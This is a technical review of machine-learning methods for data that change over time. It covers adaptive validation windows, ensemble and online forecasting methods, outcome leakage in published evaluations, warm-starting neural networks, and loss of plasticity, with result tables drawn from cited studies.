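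One method for choosing a window starts with the latest observation and doubles the window as long as the last r observations resemble the last 2r. It compares the two windows by finding the model in the family whose average loss differs most between them. If even that model's loss hardly differs, the older data are safe to include. The resulting error is within a constant factor of the best bound for any window, and provably no method can improve on that bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case. But the guarantee is little help with a handful of observations, because the error can be up to 21 times an optimum in which the estimation error is already multiplied by 21.

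With two classes, the search amounts to training a classifier on the last 2r observations with the labels of the newer half reversed. *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2025) puts the total at about log n training runs, or roughly 20 for a million observations. This is practical for some simple classifiers. A forecaster using a neural network would have to repeat all these runs whenever she updated the window, and could solve each only approximately, which weakens the guarantee.

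Baby and colleagues avoid the search by testing only the models in the pool. One of these models has trained on a large share of the post-shift data, so AWE only has to identify it. Evaluating a trained network on held-out labeled data takes far less computing than training a new one.

### How far back to look

Recent experiments show why no fixed validation window works everywhere. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) compares models in pairs, estimating the difference in their loss over an adaptive window. The better model goes on to the next pairing until one is left. Only cases on which the two models disagree affect the difference. If the two mail filters disagree on 6% of messages, the chance of picking the worse one is about 20% after one day and 1% after eight. Changes that make the mail harder for both models also cancel out,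 so the window can stay long. AWE instead scores each model separately, so it may compare one model's accuracy over eight rounds with another's over two.

Han and colleagues tested the method on two real datasets. In one, they estimated the weekly share of machine-learning preprints that were about deep learning, with only five validation papers a week. In the other, they predicted apartment prices in Dubai, with an average of about 220 validation sales a month. The table gives average squared errors for models chosen with validation windows of different lengths. For the preprints, the figures are excess errors multiplied by 1,000.

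| Validation window | Preprint topics (weeks) | Dubai apartments (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | 0.071 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 0.069 |
| 16 | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 64 | 1.7 | 0.091 |
| 256 | 1.9 | 0.095 |
| Adaptive | 2.4 | 0.071 |

The share of deep-learning papers changed slowly and there were few labels, so long windows worked best. Dubai prices moved abruptly and there were many sales, so short windows did better. The adaptive window was never the best, but it was never far behind in absolute terms. Han and colleagues set one of the constants in their theoretical threshold to zero for these tests, which again suggests that thresholds from proofs are too cautious in practice.

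In *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift*, Baranovski (2026) compared ways of weighting past validation results, using US earnings from 1975 to 2025. Each candidate model predicted hourly pay from a single characteristic. Sex was the best predictor until 1982 and education from 1983 on. With 2,000 workers per year, validating on the latest year alone detected this change first, while weighting all past years equally did not detect it until 1990. With 100 workers or fewer per year, the latest year was too noisy, and validating on it alone gave three to four times the excess error of a rule that halved the weight of past results every five years.

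Baranovski also studied flight delays, where departure hour was usually the best predictor and other characteristics overtook it only for a month or two. With 250 or more flights per month, equal weights worked best and using only the latest month worked worst. Using every flight in the latest month didn't help, because the characteristic that predicted best that month had often lost its lead by the next. AWE assumes that the process usually stays the same from one round to the next, so it would be vulnerable to short-lived changes like these.

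Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, used pairwise comparisons to choose the type of model and the length of its training window together, since flexible models need longer windows. They forecast the returns of 17 US industry portfolios from 1990 to 2016 and measured accuracy by R², the share by which the forecasts reduce the squared error of always predicting zero. Their method's R² was 0.049, 14% higher than that of the best fixed window and more than double that of a method that validated only on recent data. It also had the highest R² in each of the three recessions. Its lead over the best long window was small in the 2001 recession (0.125 against 0.117) and in the 2008 crisis (0.041 against 0.039). In the 1990 recession the long windows did worse than predicting zero, and the shortest one reached only 0.009 against the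 method's 0.027. A forecaster couldn't have known in advance which window would work best in each recession.

### The vote and the fallback

AWE combines copies of one method with different starting dates, whereas online aggregation in the French electricity study combined different forecasting methods. For each case, a neural classifier gives every category a score. AWE multiplies each model's scores by that model's estimated accuracy, adds up the results for each category and predicts the category with the highest total. It also runs the doubling test on this weighted vote. If the best single model has a higher estimated accuracy than the vote, AWE uses that model alone for the next round.

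The fallback is needed because the weights differ so little. Suppose one model in the pool is 90% accurate after a shift and six older ones are 45% accurate. The good model has twice the weight of each older model, but the six older models together have three quarters of the total weight. Baby and colleagues also tried a simple majority vote, which lowered average accuracy by up to 4.1 percentage points on satellite images and up to 3.0 on preprint titles, compared with the base learner alone.

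### Tests on images and text

The main experiments used three datasets from *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022), a collection of classification tasks whose data change over the years. The tasks were to identify the land use in satellite images from 2002 to 2017, the news category of headlines from 2012 to 2018, and the subject category of preprints from 2007 to 2022, based on their titles. The datasets give 15, 6 and 15 yearly comparisons, respectively.

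Baby and colleagues applied AWE and SAOL to five base learners. Fine-tuning continues training on new data. EWC and SI also penalise changes to network weights that were important for earlier data. IRM and CORAL are designed to learn patterns that hold in all periods. The table gives the change in average accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the base learner alone.

| Base learner | Images, AWE | Images, SAOL | Headlines, AWE | Headlines, SAOL | Titles, AWE | Titles, SAOL |
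|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | +1.83 | −3.71 | +0.72 | +0.71 | +0.56 | −3.95 |
| EWC | +2.20 | −3.50 | +0.72 | −0.53 | +0.36 | −3.87 |
| SI | +1.52 | −4.19 | +0.70 | −0.70 | +0.45 | −3.97 |
| IRM | +0.55 | −6.16 | +0.98 | +0.37 | +0.13 | −2.67 |
| CORAL | +3.24 | −2.98 | +1.10 | +0.18 | +1.67 | −1.16 |

AWE improved average accuracy in all 15 cases and beat the base learner in 149 of 180 yearly comparisons. Many of the gains are small. On preprint titles, four of the five gains are below 0.6 percentage points, and AWE won in only eight of the 15 years when used with IRM. SAOL lowered accuracy in 12 of the 15 cases, and its repeated restarts probably explain much of the loss. In most cases AWE also did better than a pool with intervals of a single length, without requiring the forecaster to choose that length.

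By the interval formulas, a pool for 16 rounds contains up to eight different models, so training AWE can take up to eight times as much computing as training the base learner alone. Training one model per round would produce at most 16, so the pool's slow growth saves little computing over such a short record. AWE also has to store the held-out labels and run the models on them after every round, although a forecaster can limit this to recent rounds. Part of AWE's gain may be unrelated to shifts, because combining several networks often improves accuracy even when the data don't change.

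The tests also provide little evidence about sudden shifts. Yao and colleagues chose datasets that change gradually because other benchmarks already covered sudden changes. They found that performance dropped by an average of 20% between the training period and later years, which is much larger than AWE's gains.

### The rounds just after a large shift

AWE's accuracy guarantee is relative to the best model in its pool, but right after a large shift every model in the pool may be bad, because none has been trained on post-shift data. Baby and colleagues acknowledge that every algorithm must lose accuracy in such rounds, in proportion to how different the new process is. After one round, the pool contains a model trained on all the post-shift data, but the mail filter has only 900 such messages, far too few to train a neural network with millions of weights.

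The accuracy estimates also take time to adjust. Suppose the old model's accuracy falls from 90% to 70% when the spammers change their wording. The next evening, a new model classifies 80% of the new mail correctly but only 60% of the old. The new model is ahead by 80% to 70% over the last day, but the old one is ahead by the same margin over the last two days. AWE switches only if its test stops at one day, which requires it to detect the ten-point difference between each model's one-day and two-day accuracy. With 100 held-out messages a day, this difference has a standard deviation of about 2.7 points for the old model, so a sensible threshold would usually detect the change. With 20 messages, the standard deviation is about 6 points, and AWE could easily keep the wrong model for another day.

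In the experiments, AWE was occasionally less accurate than the base learner, and Baby and colleagues suggest that abrupt changes may be the reason. It recovered shortly afterwards, but because each round was a year, even a quick recovery could take a year or more.

AWE is also poorly suited to recurring shifts. If the spammers return to the wording they used two years ago, the models trained mostly on data from that period have probably left the pool. The model from round 1 was trained on that wording, but also on all the data since.

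## Neural forecasters whose outcomes arrive late

AWE receives the true labels at the end of every round. A forecaster who predicts many steps ahead has to wait longer, because she can't fully score a forecast of the next H steps until H steps later. If her model learns only from fully scored forecasts, its newest training example is always H steps old. This label delay postpones learning, whereas the deployment delay in Dasari's experiments postponed the use of a model that had already learned.

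A lender who learns of defaults a year late gets no outcomes in the meantime. A time-series forecaster is better off because new readings keep arriving. Each reading reveals part of the outcome of her earlier forecasts and becomes an input to her next forecast.

### A four-day forecast after the metro opens

Suppose the bus company draws up its drivers' rosters from a forecast of passengers in each of the next 96 hours. The model issues a new forecast every hour, using the counts from the last 96 hours. The metro opens as Monday begins. The forecast issued at that moment covers Monday to Thursday, so the forecaster can score all of it when Thursday ends, but its inputs all come from before the opening. The first training example whose inputs and outcomes all come from after the opening is the forecast issued at the end of Thursday. Its outcomes are complete at the end of the following Monday,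 192 hours after the metro opened.

| Hours since the opening | New outcomes in the newest complete example | Forecasts issued since the opening | Share of their outcomes already known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 24 of 96 | 24 | 13% |
| 48 | 48 of 96 | 48 | 26% |
| 96 | 96 of 96 | 96 | 51% |

The new outcomes also reach the model for the longest horizons first. Twenty-four hours after the opening, the newest complete example is a forecast made three days before it, so the new counts are its outcomes for 73 to 96 hours ahead. The part of the model that predicts the next hour gets its first new outcome only after four days, although the forecaster could have scored a next-hour forecast after one hour.

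The known outcomes in the last column give less information than the same number of distinct counts would. After 24 hours there are 300 of them, but they compare different forecasts with the same 24 counts. Complete examples also overlap, and two consecutive ones share 95 of their 96 outcomes.

### FSNet and OneNet

Neural networks learn slowly from one example at a time and forget old patterns while learning new ones. *Learning Fast and Slow for Online Time Series Forecasting* (Pham, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduces FSNet to address both problems. The slow part of FSNet is an ordinary temporal convolutional network (TCN), which slides learned filters along the series and is updated with one small training step per example.

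The fast part is a small adapter attached to each layer. Every training step computes a gradient, the direction to move the layer's weights to reduce the latest error. The adapter turns a running average of these gradients into a short list of multipliers for the layer's weights and outputs. A few numbers can then change the whole layer at once, much like the ten multipliers in the French electricity model.

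Each layer also stores 32 earlier lists of multipliers in a memory. When the short-run average of the gradients points in nearly the opposite direction to the long-run average, FSNet retrieves the two most similar lists and blends them with the current one. Pham and colleagues tested this on a simulated series that switched abruptly between simple linear processes every 1,000 steps, with some processes returning later. Removing the memory raised the one-step-ahead error from 1.39 to 1.73. Replacing the adapters with ordinary training of the multipliers raised it to 3.32.

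OneNet, which Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *OneNet*, introduced, averages the forecasts of two networks that both keep learning. One predicts each series from its own past, and the other also uses the other series. After each round, OneNet multiplies the weight wᵢ of network i by

exp(−η · ℓᵢ)

and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Here ℓᵢ is the network's latest loss and η sets the speed of adjustment.

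This rule adjusts the weights slowly after a shift. Suppose the first network has a loss of 0 and the second a loss of 1 for 50 rounds, and then they swap. The ratio of the weights depends only on the difference between the total losses, so the second network needs another 50 rounds to get back to half the weight, whatever the value of η. OneNet therefore adds a short-run correction bᵢ to each weight wᵢ, then divides each corrected weight by the sum of both. A small third network calculates the corrections from the latest forecasts and outcomes. Zhang and colleagues reported that OneNet's average squared error was 53% lower than that of the best earlier method.

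### Evaluations that leaked the outcomes

The evaluations of FSNet and OneNet gave the models outcomes that a real forecaster would not yet have. *Fast and Slow Streams for Online Time Series Forecasting Without Information Leakage* (Lau, Shao and Yeung, 2025) explains the mistake with a four-step forecast. At step 10, the model predicts steps 8 to 11, although steps 8 to 10 have already happened. At step 11, it trains on the true values of steps 8 to 11, then predicts steps 9 to 12. The evaluation scores all four predictions, although the model has just trained on the true values for three of them. In a 96-step forecast, the model would have trained on 95 of the 96 values.

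A network that mostly memorises the latest outcomes does well in such a test, so the leak favours methods that learn fast. The leak does not affect one-step forecasts, because their outcomes are available at the next step, so FSNet's one-step result on the simulated series is still valid.

In *Proactive Model Adaptation Against Concept Drift for Online Time Series Forecasting*, Zhao and Shen (2024) measured the effect by running the same methods with and without the leak. One of the methods was PatchTST, a Transformer that cuts each series into short segments and predicts it from its own past. The table gives squared errors for 24-step forecasts. ETTh2 contains hourly readings of the temperature and load of electrical transformers, ETTm1 contains the same readings every 15 minutes, and ECL contains the hourly electricity consumption of 321 customers.

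| Method | ETTh2, leak | ETTh2, no leak | ETTm1, leak | ETTm1, no leak | ECL, leak | ECL, no leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSNet | 0.687 | 3.079 | 0.584 | 0.763 | 5.668 | 6.143 |
| OneNet | 0.532 | 2.965 | 0.173 | 1.335 | 2.074 | 9.757 |
| PatchTST | 1.664 | 2.092 | 0.245 | 0.455 | 4.085 | 4.143 |

OneNet was the best method on all three datasets with the leak, but without it PatchTST was the best on all three and OneNet was the worst on ETTm1 and ECL. Zhao and Shen report that removing the leak raised the error by 107% on average over all methods, datasets and horizons, and tended to raise it more at longer horizons. They attribute OneNet's decline to its many parameters, which make it prone to overfitting the newest examples. OneNet's 53% improvement came from evaluations with the leak, so it is poor evidence of how the method would perform in practice.

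### Learning from partial and provisional outcomes

A forecaster can shorten the delay by learning from a forecast before all its outcomes are known. Lau and colleagues do this in a method called DSOF, in which a large teacher network makes the forecast and a small student network estimates the teacher's error and corrects it.

Both networks learn from complete examples in what Lau and colleagues call the slow stream. At each step, DSOF draws a few dozen of these examples at random from a buffer of the most recent ones. The fast stream trains only the student, as soon as a new reading arrives. Suppose the model issued a forecast at noon for the next 96 hours. At 1 p.m. the first outcome is known, and the teacher makes a new forecast. DSOF then uses the 1 p.m. count, followed by the first 95 hours of the new forecast, as a provisional outcome for the noon forecast. Each hour's weight is a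 constant fraction of the previous hour's. If that fraction is 0.9, the one real count has about 10% of the total weight.

The other 90% comes from the teacher, which has one more reading than at noon but still applies the old rule to it. After the metro opens, the teacher's forecasts are too high, which makes the provisional outcomes too high as well. A student trained on them largely learns to reproduce the outdated teacher's forecasts.

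Lau and colleagues measured how much each stream contributed. The table shows some of their squared errors for forecasts 24 steps ahead. DLinear is a simple linear forecaster, and the Traffic dataset contains hourly occupancy rates of freeways around San Francisco.

| Teacher and data | Never updated | Fast stream only | Slow stream only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear, ECL | 14.7 | 13.5 | 5.04 | 4.74 |
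| PatchTST, ETTh2 | 5.21 | 4.26 | 2.02 | 1.93 |
| FSNet, Traffic | 0.761 | 0.667 | 0.364 | 0.366 |

On average, the slow stream brought nearly all the improvement, but this did not hold just after a change. In one stretch of ETTh2, the fast stream had the lower error for about 150 hours, and the slow stream did for the next 450. On a stretch of ECL with three abrupt transitions, updating less often from the slow stream lowered the error right after each transition and raised it later. Lau and colleagues compare this to the bias-variance trade-off.

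The slow stream lags because of both its buffer and the label delay. In tests, accuracy improved as the buffer grew to about 300 examples. With 300 hourly examples and a 96-hour horizon, the buffer would still contain forecasts issued before a shift for more than 16 days afterward.

*Act Now* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar division. Its fast buffer updates the forecasting network with the outcomes known so far and fills in the rest with the network's newer forecasts. A slow buffer trains a copy of the network on older, complete outcomes, using a separate processor so that training doesn't delay the forecasts. The method assumes that a newer forecast for a given hour is better than an older one, which is usually true because the newer one starts from more recent readings. But both forecasts come from the same network, so making them agree can't remove a bias that they share.

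Liang and colleagues also keep training the model during the validation period, the stretch of data set aside for choosing settings. Models usually don't train on this stretch, so they are already out of date when the test begins.

### Adjusting the model before any outcome arrives

Zhao and Shen's method, PROCEED, looks for signs of a shift in the current input. It works in four steps.

1. It trains the forecasting network on the newest complete example.
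2. It summarises that example and the current input as two lists of numbers and takes the difference. This is an estimate of how far the process has moved since the example.
3. A second, smaller network turns the difference into a few coefficients that rescale the forecasting network's weights.
4. The rescaled network makes the forecast.

The second network learns in advance how to respond to such differences. To train it, Zhao and Shen shuffle the historical data so that examples from different periods follow one another, which creates many artificial shifts. They assume that similar changes in the data call for similar changes in the forecasting network's weights, even when the situation is new. They decided against generating the whole network from the current input, because it may have a million weights and a new situation may resemble nothing in the history. PROCEED lowered the average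 error of the forecasting networks by 21.9%, and its error was 10.9% lower than that of earlier online methods.

By the end of the first Monday after the metro opens, the input contains 24 hours of low counts. PROCEED can lower its forecast that night, three days before the first forecast issued since the opening is fully scored. But its adjustment depends on what it learned from earlier drops. If most of those were public holidays, with normal traffic the next day, PROCEED would probably forecast normal traffic for Tuesday too. The input looks much the same after a holiday as after the metro opening, and only later counts can distinguish the two.

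*Unmix Drift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2027) changes how PROCEED measures the difference between the current input and the earlier example. PROCEED condenses each into one summary before comparing them, so changes in opposite directions can cancel out. If a line lost ten commuters and gained ten shoppers, a comparison of totals would show no change. Unmix Drift splits both summaries into components, compares them one by one, and then combines the differences, giving more weight to components with larger relative changes. The network learns the components, which need not correspond to recognizable groups such as commuters and shoppers. Two components worked best in the tests. Weighting them equally raised the error by 2.5% with one forecasting network and by 8.1% with another.

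Li and colleagues compared the methods without the leak on five datasets, three horizons (24, 48 and 96 steps) and three forecasting networks. Unmix Drift had a lower squared error than PROCEED in 44 of the 45 settings, but the average reduction was only 2.7%. That average may be slightly off, because for one network the published errors of DSOF and PROCEED on Traffic are identical at all three horizons, which suggests a copying mistake. To check that the gain didn't come from extra parameters, they gave a PROCEED-like method the same capacity as Unmix Drift, and in six settings its error was still higher. Both PROCEED and Unmix Drift take about 1.6 to 2.6 times as long per step as plain updating.

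### Bringing back an old model

If the forecaster has seen the new process before, she may not need to learn anything. She can switch to a model from the earlier period as soon as she recognises the pattern, without waiting for outcomes. AWE would probably have dropped that model by then. FSNet's memory keeps only old adjustments, and the network they apply to has since changed.

The Continuous Evolution Pool (Zhan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) stores whole forecasting networks, each with a mean and standard deviation that summarise the inputs it has handled. When a new input arrives, the pool picks the network with the closest values. If the input's mean is more than three of that network's standard deviations from the network's mean, the pool copies the network, and the copy specialises in the new pattern. Otherwise the existing network makes the forecast. Only the chosen network learns from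 the outcome, so the others retain what they have learned.

Zhan and colleagues tested the pool on daily exchange rates from 1990 to 2016, forecasting 30 and 60 days ahead with no leak. With a TCN as the forecasting network, the pool's average squared error was 0.412, against 0.542 for the TCN alone. The error was 3.486 for FSNet, which also builds on a TCN, and 1.130 for OneNet.

The pool helped weak networks most. It barely helped SegRNN, a recurrent network, whose error fell from 0.295 to 0.294. Chronos 2, the large pre-trained model that did poorly on French electricity demand, had an error of 0.298 without any training on these data. Over seven networks and eight datasets, the pool lowered the error in 47 of 56 cases, by 3.5% on average. On the Traffic dataset it changed nothing, because it hardly ever added a network.

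The pool recognises patterns only by their average and spread, so it treats two periods on a bus line as the same if these match, even when the daily pattern differs. It also misses moderate shifts. If the stored standard deviation for the late-evening bus were 10, like the daily noise, the average would have to move by more than 30 passengers before the pool added a network.

The pool can also delete old networks too soon. By default, it deletes a network once its idle time exceeds 1.5 times the number of forecasts it has made. With one forecast a day, a network used for a three-month winter would be deleted after 135 idle days, long before the next winter. Zhan and colleagues recommend raising the limit for yearly patterns.

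### When a model that never updates does better

Liang and colleagues noted that without the leak, online updating can do worse than leaving the model alone. Li and colleagues found that PatchTST, trained once and never updated, had a lower error than FSNet and the original OneNet in all 15 combinations of dataset and horizon. The choice of network mattered more here than fast adaptation. PatchTST rescales each input by its own average and spread, so a change in level alone disturbs it little, which probably explains much of its advantage. The TCN needs updating far more. On ECL at 24 steps, its error was 57.8 without updates and 6.3 with them, while PatchTST's was 4.2 without any.

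The next table compares methods for forecasting 96 steps ahead, all using PatchTST as the forecasting network. Plain updating means taking small training steps on complete outcomes, which arrive late.

| Method | ETTh2 | ETTm1 | Weather | ECL | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 6.178 | 0.769 | 1.311 | 6.042 | 0.403 |
| Plain updating | 5.770 | 0.674 | 1.261 | 5.791 | 0.398 |
| OneNet | 6.044 | 0.788 | 1.319 | 5.767 | 0.387 |
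| DSOF | 6.150 | 0.974 | 1.975 | 10.110 | 0.534 |
| PROCEED | 6.828 | 0.705 | 1.262 | 5.656 | 0.376 |
| Unmix Drift | 6.032 | 0.671 | 1.260 | 5.642 | 0.356 |

Plain updating is a strong baseline. It beat the frozen network in 42 of the 45 settings, and on ETTh2 at 96 steps it also beat Unmix Drift. DSOF did worse than the frozen network in 25 of the 30 settings with PatchTST or iTransformer, both Transformers.

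Lau and colleagues found the opposite for PatchTST, where DSOF beat the frozen network on all six datasets and at every horizon. But their frozen PatchTST was much weaker, which left DSOF more error to reduce. Its error at 24 steps on ETTh2 was 5.213, compared with 2.880 in Li and colleagues' study. With iTransformer on ECL, even Lau and colleagues found that the frozen network beat DSOF at every horizon. The benefit of fast adaptation therefore depends heavily on how good the model was to begin with and how carefully the researchers tuned each method.

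Never updating the network tends to work best when it already handles changes in level and the pattern changes little, because each update then adds noise and removes hardly any bias. It can also work best when the process changes faster than the outcomes arrive. For instance, as Monday begins, the newest complete four-day example covers Thursday to Sunday, and a network that learns too quickly from it would apply weekend patterns to its forecasts for the working week.

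Fast learners can fail even when labels arrive promptly. Zhan and colleagues also forecast exchange rates one day ahead, where each outcome arrives with the next reading. FSNet's error was 1.175, against 0.033 for the plain TCN.

### Undated shifts

None of these results isolates the days after a shift, because nobody has dated the shifts in the real datasets. Pham and colleagues inferred shifts from sharp peaks in the errors, mostly in the first 40% of each stream. A network that has seen little data also makes large errors, so some of the early peaks may be due to lack of data rather than a shift. Hong, Chae and colleagues (2026) add in *Dynamic Multi-period Experts for Online Time Series Forecasting* that existing methods often treat every shift as the same kind of event.

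The published errors are averages over the whole test stream, which is 10,800 hours for ETTh2. Suppose one shift tripled the error for 192 hours, the time a four-day forecaster needs to get its first example made entirely of post-shift data. A method that halved the error in those eight days would lower the average by 2.6%, about as much as Unmix Drift gained over PROCEED. The average therefore can't distinguish a fast recovery from slightly better forecasts throughout the stream. Lau and colleagues examined individual stretches but show only a few.

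In a simulated series, the dates of the shifts are known. Pham and colleagues plotted the first 200 steps after one switch in theirs and found that the ordinary TCN predicted little more than noise around zero, while FSNet picked up the pattern. But their series moves between a few simple processes, and real shifts are usually messier. Cerqueira and colleagues shuffled real data before inserting a change, but shuffling a time series would destroy the order that the forecaster is trying to predict. A researcher could insert a change without shuffling, but the series would still contain its own shifts at unknown dates.

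## Neural networks that keep training from old weights

Most of the neural forecasters in the tests above started each update from the weights they already had. The starting weights hardly matter for a linear regression, because with enough data its squared error has a single lowest point. A neural network's training error has many low points, and the starting weights influence which one training reaches. Anyone updating an outdated network therefore has to choose between continuing from its current weights and starting again from random ones.

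### What a network carries over

Suppose the mail filter is a neural network. Its early layers turn each message into a list of numbers, called features, that might reflect, for example, whether the message asks for money. The last layer, called the head, weighs the features to make the prediction. When the spammers change their wording, many of the features may still be useful even if the head's weights are wrong.

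Training also leaves behind the state of the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. Adam, a widely used optimiser, keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of the squared gradient. It sets the step size by dividing the first average by the square root of the second. With the usual settings, the first average reflects about the last 10 updates and the second about the last 1,000. After a sudden shift the gradients grow, and the second average takes longer to reflect this. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) explains that Adam then divides a large number by a much smaller one, which makes the steps large. If the gradients become ten times as large and keep the same direction, the steps are about five times their normal size after 20 updates. With few new observations, the direction of those steps depends largely on noise.

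Takahashi, Hiwa and Hiroyasu (2026), in *Matched Specialization, Different Adaptation*, showed that Adam's state can matter even when two networks predict equally well. They trained small networks in two different ways to reconstruct two signals, until both networks had nearly the same accuracy on each signal. Ten more updates favouring the neglected signal then shifted one network much further than the other. The gap was 0.195 on a scale from −1 to 1, and it fell to 0.010 when they reset Adam before those updates.

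Resetting the optimizer does not always help. In *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL* (2023), it helped reinforcement learning agents, mainly because it reset the average of squared gradients. But in *STABLE* (2026), resetting Adam at every task switch did not keep accuracy from collapsing over 100 successive image tasks.

### Overwriting useful features

Training on a few new observations can also damage the features. Suppose a very small network forecasts bus passengers. Its only feature is the number of office workers plus the number of students in town, each with a weight of 1, and its head multiplies the feature by 1. A new metro line halves the share of each group that takes the bus, but it opens during the university holidays, so the new data contain only office workers. If the forecaster trains only the head, the head falls to 0.5 and the forecasts are right for both groups. If she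 trains all the weights in small steps, the head and the weight on office workers shrink together until their product is 0.5, which leaves both at about 0.71. The weight on students stays at 1, so when term begins, the network forecasts about 0.71 passengers per student instead of 0.5.

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) proves that this happens in two-layer linear networks when the old features are good and the later cases differ greatly from the training data. Neither smaller steps nor early stopping prevents it, although early stopping did protect many coefficients in the French additive model.

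They also compared training the whole network with training only the head on ten image datasets. On images like the new training data, training the whole network gave an average accuracy of 85%, and training only the head gave 83%. On images from other sources, full training gave 59% and head-only training gave 66%. Training the head first and then the whole network beat immediate full training by one percentage point on similar images and by ten on the others. The order matters because a head that already fits the new data sends only small corrections back to the features. Full training could still beat head-only training when the old features were poor or the later images closely resembled the training data.

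### Warm starting on twice the data

Starting from old weights, called a warm start, can do harm even when nothing has shifted, as Ash and Adams (2019) found in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*. They randomly split the training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, into two halves. They trained one network on one half until it stopped improving, then continued on all the images. They trained another on all the images from random starting weights. The table gives the percentage of unseen images that each network classified correctly. The table also covers CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, and SVHN, which consists of photographed house numbers.

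| Model and optimiser | Images | Random start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer network, plain gradient descent | CIFAR-10 | 56.2 | 51.7 |
| 18-layer network, Adam | CIFAR-10 | 78.0 | 74.4 |
| 18-layer network, Adam | CIFAR-100 | 41.4 | 35.0 |
| 18-layer network, Adam | SVHN | 93.6 | 93.5 |
| 3-layer network, Adam | CIFAR-10 | 39.4 | 36.1 |
| Logistic regression, Adam | CIFAR-10 | 33.8 | 33.3 |

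The warm-started and randomly started 18-layer networks fitted the CIFAR-10 training images equally well, but the warm-started ones did worse on new images. A few passes through the first half of the training images were enough to cause this. A warm start did very little harm to logistic regression, whose training error has a single lowest point. With other learning rates and batch sizes, some warm-started networks performed as well as randomly started ones, but they took about as long to train and their final weights had little in common with the old ones.

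Ash and Adams also simulated a stream in which 1,000 new images arrived at a time, and the gap grew as the images accumulated. They reset the Adam optimizer with each new batch of images, so its old averages can't explain the gap. A more likely cause is that a network that already fits the old images gets almost no gradient from them and a large one from the new images, which then dominate the early updates.

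### Shrinking and perturbing the weights

Ash and Adams's remedy, called shrink and perturb, changes every weight θ before training continues:

θ ← λθ + noise

where λ is between 0 and 1. Shrinking makes the network less confident without changing which category it ranks highest, at least in a simple network. In a three-layer network of this kind with λ = 0.6, the category scores shrink to 0.6³, or about 22% of their old size. If the network gave one of two categories a probability of 98%, it now gives it 70%. The old images then produce errors again, so their gradients are closer in size to those of the new ones. The noise, which comes from a scaled-down random network, improved both accuracy and training time.

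In the simulated stream, λ = 0.6 gave the same accuracy as starting from random weights at every step, with much less training. Some smaller values did better than a random start.

The original experiments used no learning-rate schedule and no data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), which most practitioners would use. Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2025) used both in *Same accuracy, twice as fast* and found a smaller gap between warm and random starts. When they trained a network on 70 of CIFAR-100's categories and then on all 100, the warm start reached 65.3%, a random start 65.9%, and a warm start with shrink and perturb 66.4%. They then added a penalty for moving away from the initial random weights, left out most of the easiest and hardest old images, and cut the learning-rate schedule to a quarter of its length. This version matched the random start's accuracy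 in less than a fifth of the training steps and ended at 68.3%. Continuing from old weights can save a lot of computing, but Verwimp and colleagues kept all the old data and had plenty of new data.

Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, closed the CIFAR-10 gap without shrinking the weights before the second phase. They held the overall size of the weights constant, because weights tend to grow during training and a step of a given size then changes the network proportionally less. They also raised the learning rate again when new data arrived. A detector for jumps in the training error could trigger this increase. The higher rate has to be temporary, because a network needs small steps to converge.

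Shrink and perturb is still in use. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) shrinks the old weights to 40% of their size when building larger language models from smaller ones.

### Why pretraining still helps

The success of pretraining seems to contradict these results. Practitioners routinely train a network on a large dataset and then on a small one, and it usually does much better than a network trained only on the small dataset. Kumar and colleagues cite a case in which pretraining raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94% to 98%.

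Whether starting from old weights helps depends partly on the amount of new data. Ash and Adams trained a network on one set of images and then on varying fractions of another. When the fraction was small, starting from the old weights usually helped. As it grew, there was often a point beyond which starting from random weights did better. For some pairs of very different datasets, random weights did better even at the smallest fractions.

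Old weights provide features that a network could never learn from a few new observations, but they also steer training towards solutions that suited the old data. Their benefit shrinks as new data accumulate, so there is a crossing point after which a fresh start does better, as with the old average on the late-evening bus. Ash and Adams found no easy way to predict this point for a network. Shrink and perturb, with λ = 0.3, did at least as well as the better of the two starts at every fraction they tried, so a forecaster who used it would not need to predict the crossing point.

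Just after a shift, old weights nearly always help the forecaster. A mail filter that started from random weights would have to learn about language itself from 900 new messages. At that stage there is little reason to discard the features the network has already learned, and the greater danger is overwriting them.

### Loss of plasticity

After long training through many shifts, a network can also become worse at learning anything new. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. It differs from forgetting, which means doing worse on old data.

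In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) showed that a network that keeps training from old weights can lose the ability to learn new tasks. They trained a network on a long series of equally difficult tasks, keeping its weights from one task to the next. Each task was to tell apart two categories of object from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network classified up to 88% of unseen images correctly on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did about as well as a linear model or worse, whatever the learning rate.

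Penalising large weights and shrink and perturb both preserved the ability to learn. The researchers' own method, continual backpropagation, worked best. At every step, it gives new random weights to a tiny share of the network's least-used units. In another test, they added CIFAR-100's categories five at a time while keeping the old images. Up to 40 categories, a network that kept training from its old weights was more accurate than one retrained from scratch, but by 100 categories it was 5% less accurate, and many of its units had become almost inactive.

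Larger networks lose plasticity later. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, repeatedly trained language models with 5 million to 314 million weights on a cycle of eight languages, with 5 billion tokens (pieces of words) of each. After every cycle, they trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly it learned. Most of the models at first learned Vietnamese faster with each cycle. The model with 5 million weights got slower from the first cycle on, and the one with 83 million got slower only after the seventh.

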